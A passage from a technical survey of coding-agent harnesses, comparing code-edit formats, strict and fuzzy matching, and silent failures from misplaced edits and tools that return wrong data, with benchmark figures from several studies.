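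The simple rule also checks only one file at a time, so an agent can edit an unchanged file while relying on a function in another file that has since changed. STORM, a system for several agents working on the same code, compares everything the agent has read with the current files before it accepts a write. If it refuses the write, it returns the target file's current text, the changes since the last read and a list of other files that are out of date (*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, 2026). The agent can then plan a new edit without rereading every file.

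A stricter check also produces more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes changes that invalidate what the agent relied on from changes that leave it intact. Rewording a comment at the top of a file will make a hash check fail even if the agent is editing a function at the bottom. Usually the agent only has to read the file once more, but false alarms can happen repeatedly when several agents work in the same file.

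The rule would have done little for the agents in SWE-Touch. They edited files through the shell, which bypasses any check inside an edit tool. Even if they had used an edit tool with the check, it could only have made them reread the user's code, and they would still have had to decide that the code was wrong.

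## Code-editing formats and how often their edits fail

To change code, an agent has to write the change in a notation that the harness can apply, known as an edit format. Most formats combine the new text with an anchor that marks where the text belongs. An anchor can be a quotation from the file, a line number or the name of a function. If the anchor is wrong, the edit can fail even though the new code is right.

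### One change in seven formats

The missing colon in `primes.py` is small enough to write out in each format. Suppose that lines 18 to 20 of the file are:

```
    primes = []
    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
        if is_prime(num):
```

In the whole-file format, the agent writes out all of `primes.py` with the colon added, and the harness overwrites the old version. There is no anchor that could fail to match, but the model has to copy every line that should stay the same, and a copying mistake raises no error. The main failure that does raise an error is a rewrite cut off at the model's output limit, if the harness checks for that. *Editing format*, a documentation page for the open-source coding assistant Aider, describes this format as the easiest for a model to use. Aider makes it the default for lesser-known models, although it uses many tokens and limits the size of the files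 an agent can edit.

SWE-agent's `edit` command uses a line range:

```
edit 19:19
    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
end_of_edit
```

In a line-range edit, the model must give the correct first and last line numbers, but it doesn't repeat the old text. The harness replaces those lines with the new text. It can refuse a line number beyond the end of the file, but a number that is off by one is still valid, so the edit lands on the wrong line. Line-range edits can therefore go wrong silently, whereas edits that quote the old text fail cleanly, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found when it compared the two.

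Search/replace quotes the old text and then gives the new text:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
=======
    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Anthropic's `str_replace` command works the same way, but it takes the old and new text as two arguments instead of using markers. Both the command and a strict harness for the marker format accept an edit only if the quoted text matches the file exactly, including whitespace, and occurs only once. If another function in `primes.py` contained the same `for` line, the agent would also have to quote a neighbouring line.

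A unified diff is the format that the version-control tool git prints when a programmer asks what has changed:

```
--- a/primes.py
+++ b/primes.py
@@ -18,3 +18,3 @@
     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
         if is_prime(num):
```

A minus sign marks a line to delete and a plus sign a line to add. Lines that begin with a space are context, which stays in the file and helps to locate the change. The line with the @ signs is the header of this block, or hunk, and shows that the hunk starts at line 18 and covers three lines in both the old and the new version. The model therefore has to copy the context and the deleted line exactly, choose the right marker for every line and count the lines correctly. Standard patch programs can accept a small mismatch in the context, but they reject a hunk that differs more from the file or whose counts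 don't match its lines.

OpenAI's `apply_patch` tool, which Codex uses, takes a variant of the diff known as V4A:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: primes.py
@@ def get_primes(limit):
     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
         if is_prime(num):
*** End Patch
```

This format has no line numbers or counts to get wrong. The header can name the enclosing function instead, and the harness finds where to apply the edit by matching the context and deleted lines. The patch fails if those lines differ from the file or if the model leaves out a required marker.

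The programmer Can Bölük designed a format with hash-tagged lines for a coding agent that he maintains, and described it in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). When the agent reads a file, every line arrives with its number and a short code computed from its contents:

```
18:a3|    primes = []
19:f1|    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
20:0e|        if is_prime(num):
```

To fix the bug, the agent asks the harness to replace line `19:f1` and supplies the new line. The model has to reproduce only those few characters instead of the old code. The harness recomputes the tag for line 19 and refuses the edit if the result is no longer `f1`, which also catches changes made since the agent read the file. A two-digit hexadecimal tag has only 256 possible values, so a wrong line will match by chance about once in 256 cases.

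The last format edits the code's syntax tree, the structure a parser builds when it divides a program into functions, loops and expressions. Tools for analysing code describe a change as a script of operations on this tree, such as inserting or deleting a node. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), Cheng, Cao and colleagues argue that these scripts suit language models badly because they require a special language unlike ordinary program text, and because they typically ignore changes to spaces and comments and so can't reproduce a file exactly. The format is also hard to apply to the bug in `primes.py`, because Python's own parser can't build a tree for a file with a missing colon.

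A looser version names one part of the tree and replaces its full text:

```
replace function get_primes
def get_primes(limit):
    primes = []
    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
        if is_prime(num):
            primes.append(num)
    return primes
```

When an edit replaces a whole function, the model must give the function's name and rewrite all of it, including unchanged lines. The harness finds where the function begins and ends, and rejects the edit if no function has that name. Editing by name also works for configuration files, where every value has a named field. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) proposes a system in which the model specifies only the field and its new value, and an ordinary program edits the file.

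### Strict and tolerant matching

Whether an edit fails also depends on how strictly the harness compares the text quoted in the edit with the file. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* tries nine matching methods in order, starting with an exact comparison, and stops at the first that works. Later methods ignore trailing spaces, the amount of whitespace or the indentation, and two accept a passage whose first and last lines match but whose middle is only similar.

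This harness would probably accept the faulty quotation from the `primes.py` example, which had eight spaces before `for` where the file has four. But the agent probably made the same mistake in its replacement text. If the harness inserts that text as written, the line will be wrongly indented and Python still won't run the file. A harness that tolerates indentation errors in the quotation therefore also has to correct them in the replacement.

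Tolerating malformed edits can greatly reduce failures. Aider's 2023 article *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* lists common faults in GPT-4's diffs. The model left out comments, blank lines or plus signs, or removed the indentation that all the lines shared. Aider's harness tries to repair each of these faults, for example by shifting the indentation or splitting a large hunk into smaller ones. When the developer switched these repairs off, editing errors on Aider's benchmark rose ninefold.

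A very low success rate can reflect the test harness as much as the model. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* reports that between 0% and 2% of unified diffs succeeded when its harness treated any mismatch in the context as a failure. The paper describes this rate as a lower bound because real patch tools tolerate some mismatches. It also distinguishes edits that apply from edits that are correct, since a looser match can put the change in the wrong place.

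### SWE-agent without its edit command

When Yang and colleagues removed SWE-agent's `edit` command, GPT-4 Turbo had to change files with ordinary shell commands. Its resolve rate on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% (54 tasks) to 10.3% (31 tasks). By the approximation used for the other SWE-agent results, the 95% interval for this difference is about 2 to 13 points, so the drop is larger than sampling error would explain.

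Part of the loss comes from removing the linter along with the edit command. SWE-agent resolved 45 tasks with the edit command but no linter, and 31 with neither. This smaller difference has an interval from about −1 to 10 percentage points. The result favours a compact edit command over the shell for GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't show that line ranges are a good format, because the ablation didn't test quoted text or diffs.

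### Search/replace and unified diffs

Aider's 2023 article is an early and much-quoted comparison of formats. Its developer tested GPT-4 Turbo on 89 tasks that each required moving a method out of a class in a large Python file. He designed the tasks to provoke what he called laziness, in which the model writes a comment such as "…include original method body…" instead of the code. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search/replace and 61% with unified diffs. An older GPT-4 went from 26% to 59%. (Bölük's article attributes this second pair of figures to GPT-4 Turbo by mistake.)

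Aider credits the improvement mainly to less laziness, on the theory that a model is more rigorous when it writes in a format meant for a program to read. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, but the gain of 41 points amounts to about 36 tasks. Most of the gain must therefore have other causes, such as fewer edits that failed to apply or less code left out without a comment.

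The two formats also worked similarly. Aider told the model to leave line numbers out of its diffs, then treated each hunk as a search/replace edit. It searched for the context and deleted lines and replaced them with the context and added lines. The prompt also asked the model to replace a whole function or block at once instead of changing scattered lines. Without that request, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%.

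In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking for most models. They used 1,000 real changes to files of 40 to 1,000 lines in five programming languages. In the most relevant of their three tests, the model received the old and new versions of a file and had to write the edit that turns the old version into the new one. This tests whether a model can use the edit format without also testing whether it can solve the programming problem. Each model had one attempt, with a description and an example of the format in its prompt. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right file, ignoring blank lines.

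| Model | Unified diff | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search/replace helps because each edit is self-contained. In a unified diff, the model also has to predict line numbers, match the length of each hunk and keep the right number of context lines. They do not specifically explain why GPT-4.1 nano did far worse with search/replace.

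They also tried two simplified diffs. One replaced the numbers in the header with dots, much as Aider had done. GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 69%, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly. The change should have made the task easier, because their harness used the numbers only to settle ambiguities. The other version replaced the plus, minus and space with the words ADD, DEL and CON, and GPT-4.1's score fell to 8%. A notation that looks clearer to a person can be harder for a model that has seen millions of ordinary diffs. None of these models used extended reasoning, so current agents would probably score higher.

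### Line numbers and hash tags

Cheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each format, so that no model had to use a format it hadn't been trained on. They trained every copy on the same set of Python edits, written in that copy's format. The table shows the average share of tasks on which the edited program passed its tests, over five sets of benchmark results.

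| Format | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Unified diff without context lines | 14.1% |
| Unified diff with three context lines | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the code | 37.7% |
| Quoted text, shortest unique quotation | 45.7% |
| Quoted text, at least three context lines | 54.4% |
| Whole function | 57.3% |
| Whole program | 57.1% |

The unified diffs in this experiment tested how well the model tracked line numbers, because Cheng and colleagues' patch tool skipped the usual comparison with the context and put each change at the line the model had named. Almost every edit therefore applied, but a linter found serious damage in the resulting code. Some of the edits with quoted text, by contrast, didn't apply and left the program unchanged, because the model had quoted too little and the text occurred more than once.

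Quoted text can also be ambiguous when no model is involved. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, took 97 edits with known answers and had a program write each one in several formats. Unified diffs reproduced the right file every time, but search/replace failed on 11 edits because the quoted text occurred more than once. Six of the 11 were in prose documents and the rest in short Python and JavaScript programs. Liu's harness changed the first match, so these edits produced wrong files without an error message. A harness that requires a single match would have rejected them.

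The perfect score for unified diffs shows only that the notation works when a program calculates the line numbers. Liu's own format, in which the model names ranges of lines to copy and writes new text between them, is just as sensitive to small errors in line numbers, because a shifted range omits a line that should be kept or copies one that should be removed. When Liu randomly shifted each correct line number by at most one, the share of files that came out exactly right fell from 100% to 15%.

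Bölük designed his hash tags to keep the brevity of line numbers and add a check. To test them, he took files from the source code of React, a JavaScript library, and inserted small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. An agent received a plain-English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. Its work counted as correct if the file matched the original after formatting. He ran 180 tasks three times each with sixteen models and three edit tools: a patch tool in OpenAI's style, string replacement and hash-tagged lines.

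The patch tool was the worst for nearly every model, and hash-tagged lines matched or beat string replacement for most. The weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded on 6.7% of tasks with the patch tool and 68.3% with another tool, presumably hash-tagged lines, though the article doesn't specify. Gemini 3 Flash gained 5 points over string replacement, reaching 78.3%.

The most dramatic figure therefore reflects one unsuitable format more than the merits of hash tags. The test also had no tool with plain line numbers, so its results can't separate the effect of the hashes from the effect of not having to quote the old code. A fix counted as correct only if it restored the original file, so an agent that repaired the bug in another valid way got no credit.

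### Rewriting whole files and functions

Rewriting more of the code avoids most anchor failures, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it can also improve the code. They argue that models learn mostly from complete, well-formed programs, so writing a few disconnected lines is unnatural for them. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, rewriting whole functions scored 64.9%, compared with 63.9% for whole programs and 62.2% for edits that quoted text. These differences are small, and the programs were short.

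How many extra tokens a full rewrite uses depends on the length of the file. Liu counted the tokens needed to express the same correct edits. In documents of several paragraphs, a full rewrite took 695 tokens on average and search/replace took 45. In short Python functions, a full rewrite took 54, search/replace 38 and a unified diff 55. Cheng and colleagues also found that diffs saved few or no tokens on short code and more as the code grew. Bölük quotes the company behind the Cursor editor as saying that full rewrites did better than Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines.

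Longer files also give a model more chances to change something by accident. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* asked models to change values in configuration files by rewriting each file in full. A Claude Sonnet model did this correctly 97.6% of the time. A smaller "Flash" model was correct 2.4% of the time, because it reformatted almost every file. The resulting changes ran to 921 lines, which a reviewer would have to read to find the intended one. The edits still applied, so a test that counts only format errors would have given the smaller model a good score.

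### Separate editor models and learned choices

In some systems, the main agent doesn't write edits itself. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness in which the main agent describes a change in ordinary language. A second, cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, then reads the file and writes the edit, either as search/replace blocks or as a full rewrite. Another call to GPT-5 mini picks out the parts of a file that the main agent needs to see. The paper compared this harness with a standard one in which the agent used Anthropic's string-replacement tool directly. GPT-5 attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times, and the other models attempted 100 of them twice.

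| Main model | Edits without format errors, direct | With helper models | Resolve rate, direct | With helper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% | 95.9% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% | 93.9% | 56.7% | 59.4% |

The first column shows how often string replacement fails in real agent runs. GPT-5 made 2.86 edit calls per task, and 6.6% of them had a format error, or about one failed edit every five tasks. The other three models failed on 18% to 24% of their edits. Zhang and colleagues also note that even GPT-5 made format errors in a noticeable share of its edits on Polyglot, Aider's later benchmark.

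The resolve rates rose much less than the edit success rates. Many of the failed edits probably did not change the outcome, either because the agent corrected them with an extra step or because the task failed for another reason. The gains in resolve rate are also hard to distinguish from chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on these 500 tasks would typically take nine runs of each version.

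Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do the editor's job and choose between search/replace and a full rewrite. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its edited file matched the known answer. In agent runs, the share of its edits without format errors rose from 68.6% to 81.1%. When they trained the same model to use only search/replace, that share reached 80.2%, and the agent resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 69.9% when the model could choose. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from practice at writing edits. Letting the model choose a format mainly reduced the cost of the run, from $245 to $216.

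Cheng and colleagues found a similar benefit from training models to choose the shorter of two formats. The trained models picked the shorter one more than 90% of the time and used over 30% fewer tokens on longer code, with about the same accuracy. Stronger models given only instructions and a few examples chose poorly. A model that writes both formats well may therefore still need training, or a rule in the harness, to choose between them.

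### Why the rankings conflict

The comparisons disagree about which format is best, but they also asked the models to do different things.

| Comparison | The model's task | Could it retry a failed edit? | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Move a method out of a class | Yes | Unified diff without line numbers | Search/replace |
| Glukhov and colleagues | Write down a change it was given | No | Search/replace, for larger models | Diff with word markers |
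| Cheng and colleagues | Change a short program | Only in a repair stage on one benchmark | Whole function | Unified diff without context |
| Liu | None: a program wrote the edits | No | Unified diff, among others | Search/replace |
| Bölük | Undo a small bug | Yes | Hash-tagged lines, for most models | Patch in OpenAI's style |

The name "unified diff" covers several formats here. Cheng and colleagues' harness relied entirely on the line numbers, Aider's ignored them, and Glukhov and colleagues' used them only to settle ambiguities. Models are poor at line numbers, so it isn't surprising that unified diffs did badly in Cheng and colleagues' harness and well in Aider's. A developer who reads only the rankings could choose the right format but apply it in the wrong way.

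Models are also trained on different formats. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to write V4A patches. When Glukhov and colleagues asked it for a unified diff without describing the format, it wrote V4A more than half of the time. It scored 34% without the description and 76% with it. Models from other companies can have trouble with OpenAI's format. In Bölük's test, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. With string replacement, only about 20% of GLM-4.7's edits failed in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The tasks were different, but the size of the gap is consistent with Bölük's view that these models are unfamiliar with OpenAI's format.

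Fine-tuning can close such gaps. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models to write tests for reported bugs as search/replace edits. The share of tasks on which the edits applied cleanly rose from 18% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 31% to 85% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was already at 85% and didn't improve. Even after training, none of the models wrote a working test for more than about 14% of the bugs, so most of the edits that applied cleanly still didn't produce a working test.

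Tests that allow only one attempt make formats that reject a bad edit with an error look worse than they are in practice. The test counts the rejected edit as a complete failure, but an agent may need only one more step to correct it. If a format misplaces an edit without an error, the agent has no reason to retry.

Several authors also have a stake in the results. Aider's article reports tests of its developer's own design on a benchmark he wrote. Bölük invented the hash-tagged format and maintains the free agent that offers it. He was also arguing against companies that restrict outside harnesses, after Google had disabled his account. Liu, Cheng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each propose the method that performs best in their own paper. Some of Cheng's co-authors work at Alibaba and most of Zhang's at Microsoft, and both companies sell coding assistants. Glukhov and colleagues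 work for JetBrains, which sells code editors, but their benchmark included no format of their own.

### Fewer failed edits and better recovery

A format can help an agent by preventing failed edits or by making them easier to correct, and it can do one without the other. Suppose one format fails on 5% of first attempts, and half of the second attempts succeed. Another fails on 25% of first attempts, but the errors are easy to fix and 90% of second attempts succeed. Both formats succeed on 97.5% of edits within two attempts. Agents recover from a much larger share of failures with the second format, but they need an extra step for one edit in four instead of one in twenty.

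Almost all of the evidence concerns the first kind of help. Glukhov and Liu tested single edits, so they did not measure recovery. One of Cheng and colleagues' benchmarks includes a second stage in which the model repairs its program after failed tests, but they report only pass rates for that stage, not how often the model corrected an edit that had failed to apply. Zhang and colleagues report that edit calls fell from 2.86 to 2.33 per task when they added only the editor model, which they attribute to fewer retries, but they don't report how often a retry succeeded. Aider mentions that the model sometimes failed to produce a valid diff even after several requests, but gives no rate.

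Bölük's agents could retry, so his success rates combine the two effects. Grok Code Fast 1 had a success rate of only 6.7% with the patch tool even though it could retry, which suggests that it seldom recovered from failed patches. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens with a different tool, which Bölük attributes to the end of its retry loops. A model that doesn't know a notation is likely to repeat its mistake when it retries.

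Yang and colleagues measured recovery directly, reporting a 57.2% success rate after a rejected edit, but the figure covers only one format and one model. The rejections came from SWE-agent's linter, not from faulty anchors. A format that prevents easy mistakes leaves mainly hard edits to retry, so a fair comparison of recovery across formats would have to start from equivalent failed edits. None of these studies made such a comparison.

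The formats differ in what the agent has to do after a failed edit. After a whitespace mismatch or an outdated hash, it has to view the lines again and copy them. If the search text matches several places, it has to quote more of the surrounding code, which may already be in its prompt. If a unified diff has a wrong line count, the harness can work out the correct count from the hunk itself, so it doesn't need to send the error back to the model.

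## Edits and commands that go wrong without an error message

An agent can correct a failed edit only once it learns that the edit failed. After a silent failure, it may not find out until a later test fails or it rereads the file for another reason. It then has to work out which earlier steps went wrong.

An agent's error can take many steps to become visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The median step was 7 for the error that decided the run's outcome, about 12 for the point after which the agent never got back on course, and about 16 for the first visible sign of the error. The annotators placed these points with hindsight. Most of the errors began with the agent's own wrong beliefs or assumptions, so the figures don't measure how often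 tools hide errors.

### Edits in the wrong place

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi measured how often a harness puts an edit in the wrong place without reporting an error. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files, and Althoubi defined the correct result of each edit before any harness applied it. A program wrote the edits in several formats, so the test involved no model. Althoubi then changed the indentation or added or deleted lines above the target, to imitate a file that changes after the agent has read it.

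The table shows the outcomes for edits to a single place. For whole functions, it gives the result in an undisturbed file.

| Format | Right place | Wrong place, no error | Not applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Quoted text, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Quoted text, fuzzy match | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 46.4–62.5% |
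| Line range | 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Whole function, undisturbed file | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |

The test almost guarantees the 99.1% for line ranges, because a shift makes the old line numbers wrong. The figure doesn't measure how often shifts happen. An agent can cause this error itself by adding an import at the top of a file and then using the old line numbers further down. SWE-agent reduces this risk by showing the renumbered text around each edit, and hash-tagged lines would catch most of the remaining errors.

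Whole-function edits went wrong even in unchanged files because some files contain several functions with the same name, such as `close` methods in two different classes. A harness could avoid this by rejecting ambiguous names or requiring the class name as well.

Edits specified by exact quotation or unified diff never changed the wrong place in a file. For quotations, this depends on the harness refusing any that occur more than once. When Althoubi had the harness use the first match instead, 2.0% of exact matches and 2.3% of matches that ignored whitespace went wrong without an error message.

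Fuzzy matching accepts a passage that is similar enough to the quoted text. It misplaced 2.3% of edits to a single place, but 39.3% of edits to several places. Each part of a multi-place edit quotes less text, so more passages in the file resemble it. The fuzzy matcher never rejected one of these edits, so none of its mistakes produced an error message. On 55 single-place edits from another codebase, the Python library `requests`, its error rate was 2.5%.

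### Robust-Apply

Althoubi proposes a procedure called Robust-Apply, which accepts an approximate match only if it is clearly better than any other. It works as follows:

1. Check the length of the anchor. If it is below a minimum of 2 (presumably lines), refuse the edit.
2. Look for an exact match, then for a match that ignores whitespace. If there is exactly one, make the edit there.
3. Otherwise, find the two passages most similar to the anchor and give each a similarity score, *s*₁ for the best and *s*₂ for the runner-up.
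4. Make the edit at the best match only if *s*₁ ≥ 0.90 and *s*₁ − *s*₂ ≥ 0.20.
5. In all other cases, leave the file unchanged and return an error.

Suppose an agent misspells a variable when it quotes the loop it wants to edit. If that loop scores 0.95 and the next most similar passage scores 0.60, the edit goes through. But if another function contains a similar loop that scores 0.85, the margin is only 0.10 and the harness rejects the edit. The harness also rejects a quotation that matches two passages exactly, because their scores are equal and the margin is zero.

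Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, when the standard patch program placed part of a diff at a shifted location. The silent error rate stayed at or below 0.05% when Althoubi varied the similarity floor and the margin. The tradeoff is that Robust-Apply applied only 51% of single edits in disturbed files, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching.

Ignoring whitespace and refusing ambiguous quotations did about as well. In the table above, that method applied 57.1% of edits and misplaced none. The similarity scores therefore seem to add little for ordinary quotations, though the two percentages may not cover exactly the same mix of trials. *Look Before You Leap* recommends exact or whitespace-insensitive matching as the simplest safe default.

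### How much tolerance is worth

A more tolerant harness produces fewer visible failures but more silent ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a silent error is than a retry.

For every 100 disturbed edits in the table, whitespace-insensitive matching rejects 42.9 and fuzzy matching misplaces 2.3. If the agent can correct each rejected edit with one retry, fuzzy matching saves about 19 retries for every silent error it causes, so it is worthwhile if a silent error is less harmful than 19 extra retries. A misplaced edit that breaks the next test might take the agent a few steps to fix, but one that the tests don't cover could end up in the finished code.

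The tradeoff is much worse for edits that change several places. Fuzzy matching misplaced 39.3% of these, so even if a strict harness refused all of them, fuzzy matching would avoid only about 2.5 retries for each silent error it introduced.

This calculation makes strict matching look better than it is because it leaves out failed retries, and SWE-agent's retries often failed. A model that recovers poorly from errors gains more from a tolerant harness, as long as something else, such as a good test suite, catches the misplaced edits.

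The trade-off also affects comparisons between harnesses. Counting failed edits favours tolerant harnesses, such as the one with nine matching methods described earlier, because a misplaced edit counts as a success. To evaluate such a harness, a developer needs to know where the edits were made as well as how many were applied.

Althoubi's exact rates may not hold for real agents. A program generated the disturbances, and models also make other mistakes, such as leaving out a comment or misquoting code from memory. No agents worked on tasks in the experiment, apart from a small check with 9 edits and 42 commands from a Claude model, all valid. An agent that saw the revised file or ran the tests would catch some of the misplaced edits, so fewer would stay hidden than the table suggests.

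### Shell commands

Althoubi also tested a tool that checks shell commands before they run. It parses the command with the shell's parser, looks up whether the requested program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from that program's help text. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth are valid, and the rest contain a syntax error, a nonexistent program or an invalid option.

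The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from real options that were missing from the extracted lists. When the verifier skipped one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many invalid commands, but the benchmark contained no errors of that type. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands without any false alarms.

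These results have less bearing on silent failures than the edit results do, because a shell usually reports a syntax error or an unknown program, and most programs reject an unknown option. The recall may also be too high, because the benchmark and the verifier both use help text to decide which options exist. Invalid commands are less common among real agents than in the benchmark. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in every 1,000 commands the selective version would flag about 48 of the 50 invalid ones and about 67 valid ones.

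Many silent failures in a shell come from valid commands. A `sed` command that replaces a word exits normally even if the word isn't in the file. If an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to see only the end of the test results, the shell reports the exit status of `tail`, which is normally success even when the tests fail. The shell option `pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails.

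Stricter settings can also cause silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a production agent system, describes a monitoring script that used `pipefail` together with a setting that stops a script at the first error. Invalid characters in the input made one command abort, which stopped the script and left the monitor down for seven days. According to a summary in *Outcome Monitors*, people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures in that system.

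### Tools that return wrong data

A tool can also run normally and return wrong data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these silent faults with visible ones in 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted the tasks, and in each faulty run one tool call went wrong once. The visible faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. For the silent fault, the harness altered the returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

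The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a visible error and 58.8% of runs with corrupted data. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so in some of the corrupted-data runs they probably flagged the result without detecting the corruption. The rates for the three visible faults were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

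Kraishan tested an instruction to check every result on one pair of Claude models, and it did not help. The longer warning in ToolMaze helped Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but ToolMaze's wrong data is easier to recognise than Kraishan's. Models with extended reasoning mentioned a problem 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without it, though they may have noticed problems without mentioning them.

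The corrupted data had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. Runs with corrupted data ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. But the fault changed only what the agent read. If an agent tells a user the wrong account balance, the account itself does not change, so a benchmark that checks only the account will miss the error.

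In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found large drops in success even with stronger models. They replayed recorded e-commerce workflows up to a chosen step, inserted either the correct value, an open error or a plausible wrong value (a silent error), and let the agent continue. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success rates ranged from 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% after an open error, and 28% to 40% after a silent error. The models detected the silent error in only 21% to 34% of runs. Wrong categories were especially damaging because a label such as "blockchain" for a customer who watches local football looks wrong only in context.

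The agent often failed even after noticing the error. It could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Among runs where it noticed the error, it succeeded 65.5% of the time if it repeated the call and 38.7% if it did not. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave three models an extra step to consider whether each result was trustworthy. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their final success rates improved only slightly, and Opus 4.8's did not improve at all.

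Repeating a call may not help if the tool is still faulty. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the output of data-analysis tools while leaving the source tables intact, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. A GPT model's success rate fell by 26 to 39 points, depending on the agent framework. Rerunning the task helped when only the first result was wrong. When the fault persisted, agents sometimes checked their answer and still adopted the wrong one.

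### Warning the agent or withholding the result

A harness can test for some of these errors. *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, for example, that a price is always positive or that a returned flight number matches the requested one. If a result breaks a rule, the harness keeps the result but adds a notice with the broken rule and a list of tools the agent could use to recover. The agent can ignore the notice.

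On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notices raised the completion rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% (35 of 320 runs) to 28.1% (90 of 320). The 95% interval for the gain is 11 to 23 percentage points. The prompt warned the models about faulty tools in both versions, so that warning doesn't explain the gain.

The list of tools seems to have helped more than the explanation of what was wrong. In one follow-up test, two DeepSeek models completed 40 of 114 runs with the specific notice and 43 with a generic warning that kept the list. In another test, where the generic warning was added to every result, the models completed 43 of 114 runs when it included the list and 30 when it didn't, compared with 29 when there was no warning. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the explanation. The list may also be unusually helpful in ToolMaze, where several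 tools can often do the same job.

The monitor also depends on the wrong data looking unusual. When the researchers tested it on faults based on the incidents in *When Errors Become Narratives*, it detected about 46% of them and task completion did not improve. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested the same monitor on faults that gave it almost nothing to detect. An agent asked a catalogue how many records met two or three conditions, and the server returned a plausible but wrong count, for instance by ignoring one of the conditions. Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs without the monitor and 72.2% with it.

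The paper's own system, SilentGuard, detects such faults by sending extra queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 human samples. The counts of liver samples and samples from other organs must add up to 100. If the server ignores the organ filter, both queries return 100, and the sum is 200.

Detection alone again did little. The table shows how often the seven models gave a wrong answer under each way the harness used this check.

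| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% |

When models were allowed to give no number, their rates of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, whereas withholding the number kept the rate below 4% for every model. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% for three GPT-5.6 models, and it did not reduce the open models' accuracy on fault-free tasks.

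Like Robust-Apply, SilentGuard provides this protection by rejecting doubtful results. It does not find the correct count, and under a fault its agents mostly reported that they could not determine it. That is reasonable in this benchmark, where the same fault recurs on every call. If a fault clears after a call or two, repeating every call works better.

The team built the benchmark around faults that its check can mostly detect, but similar faults are common in real services. The team tested 15 public research services, and 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. In the worst case, a service ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

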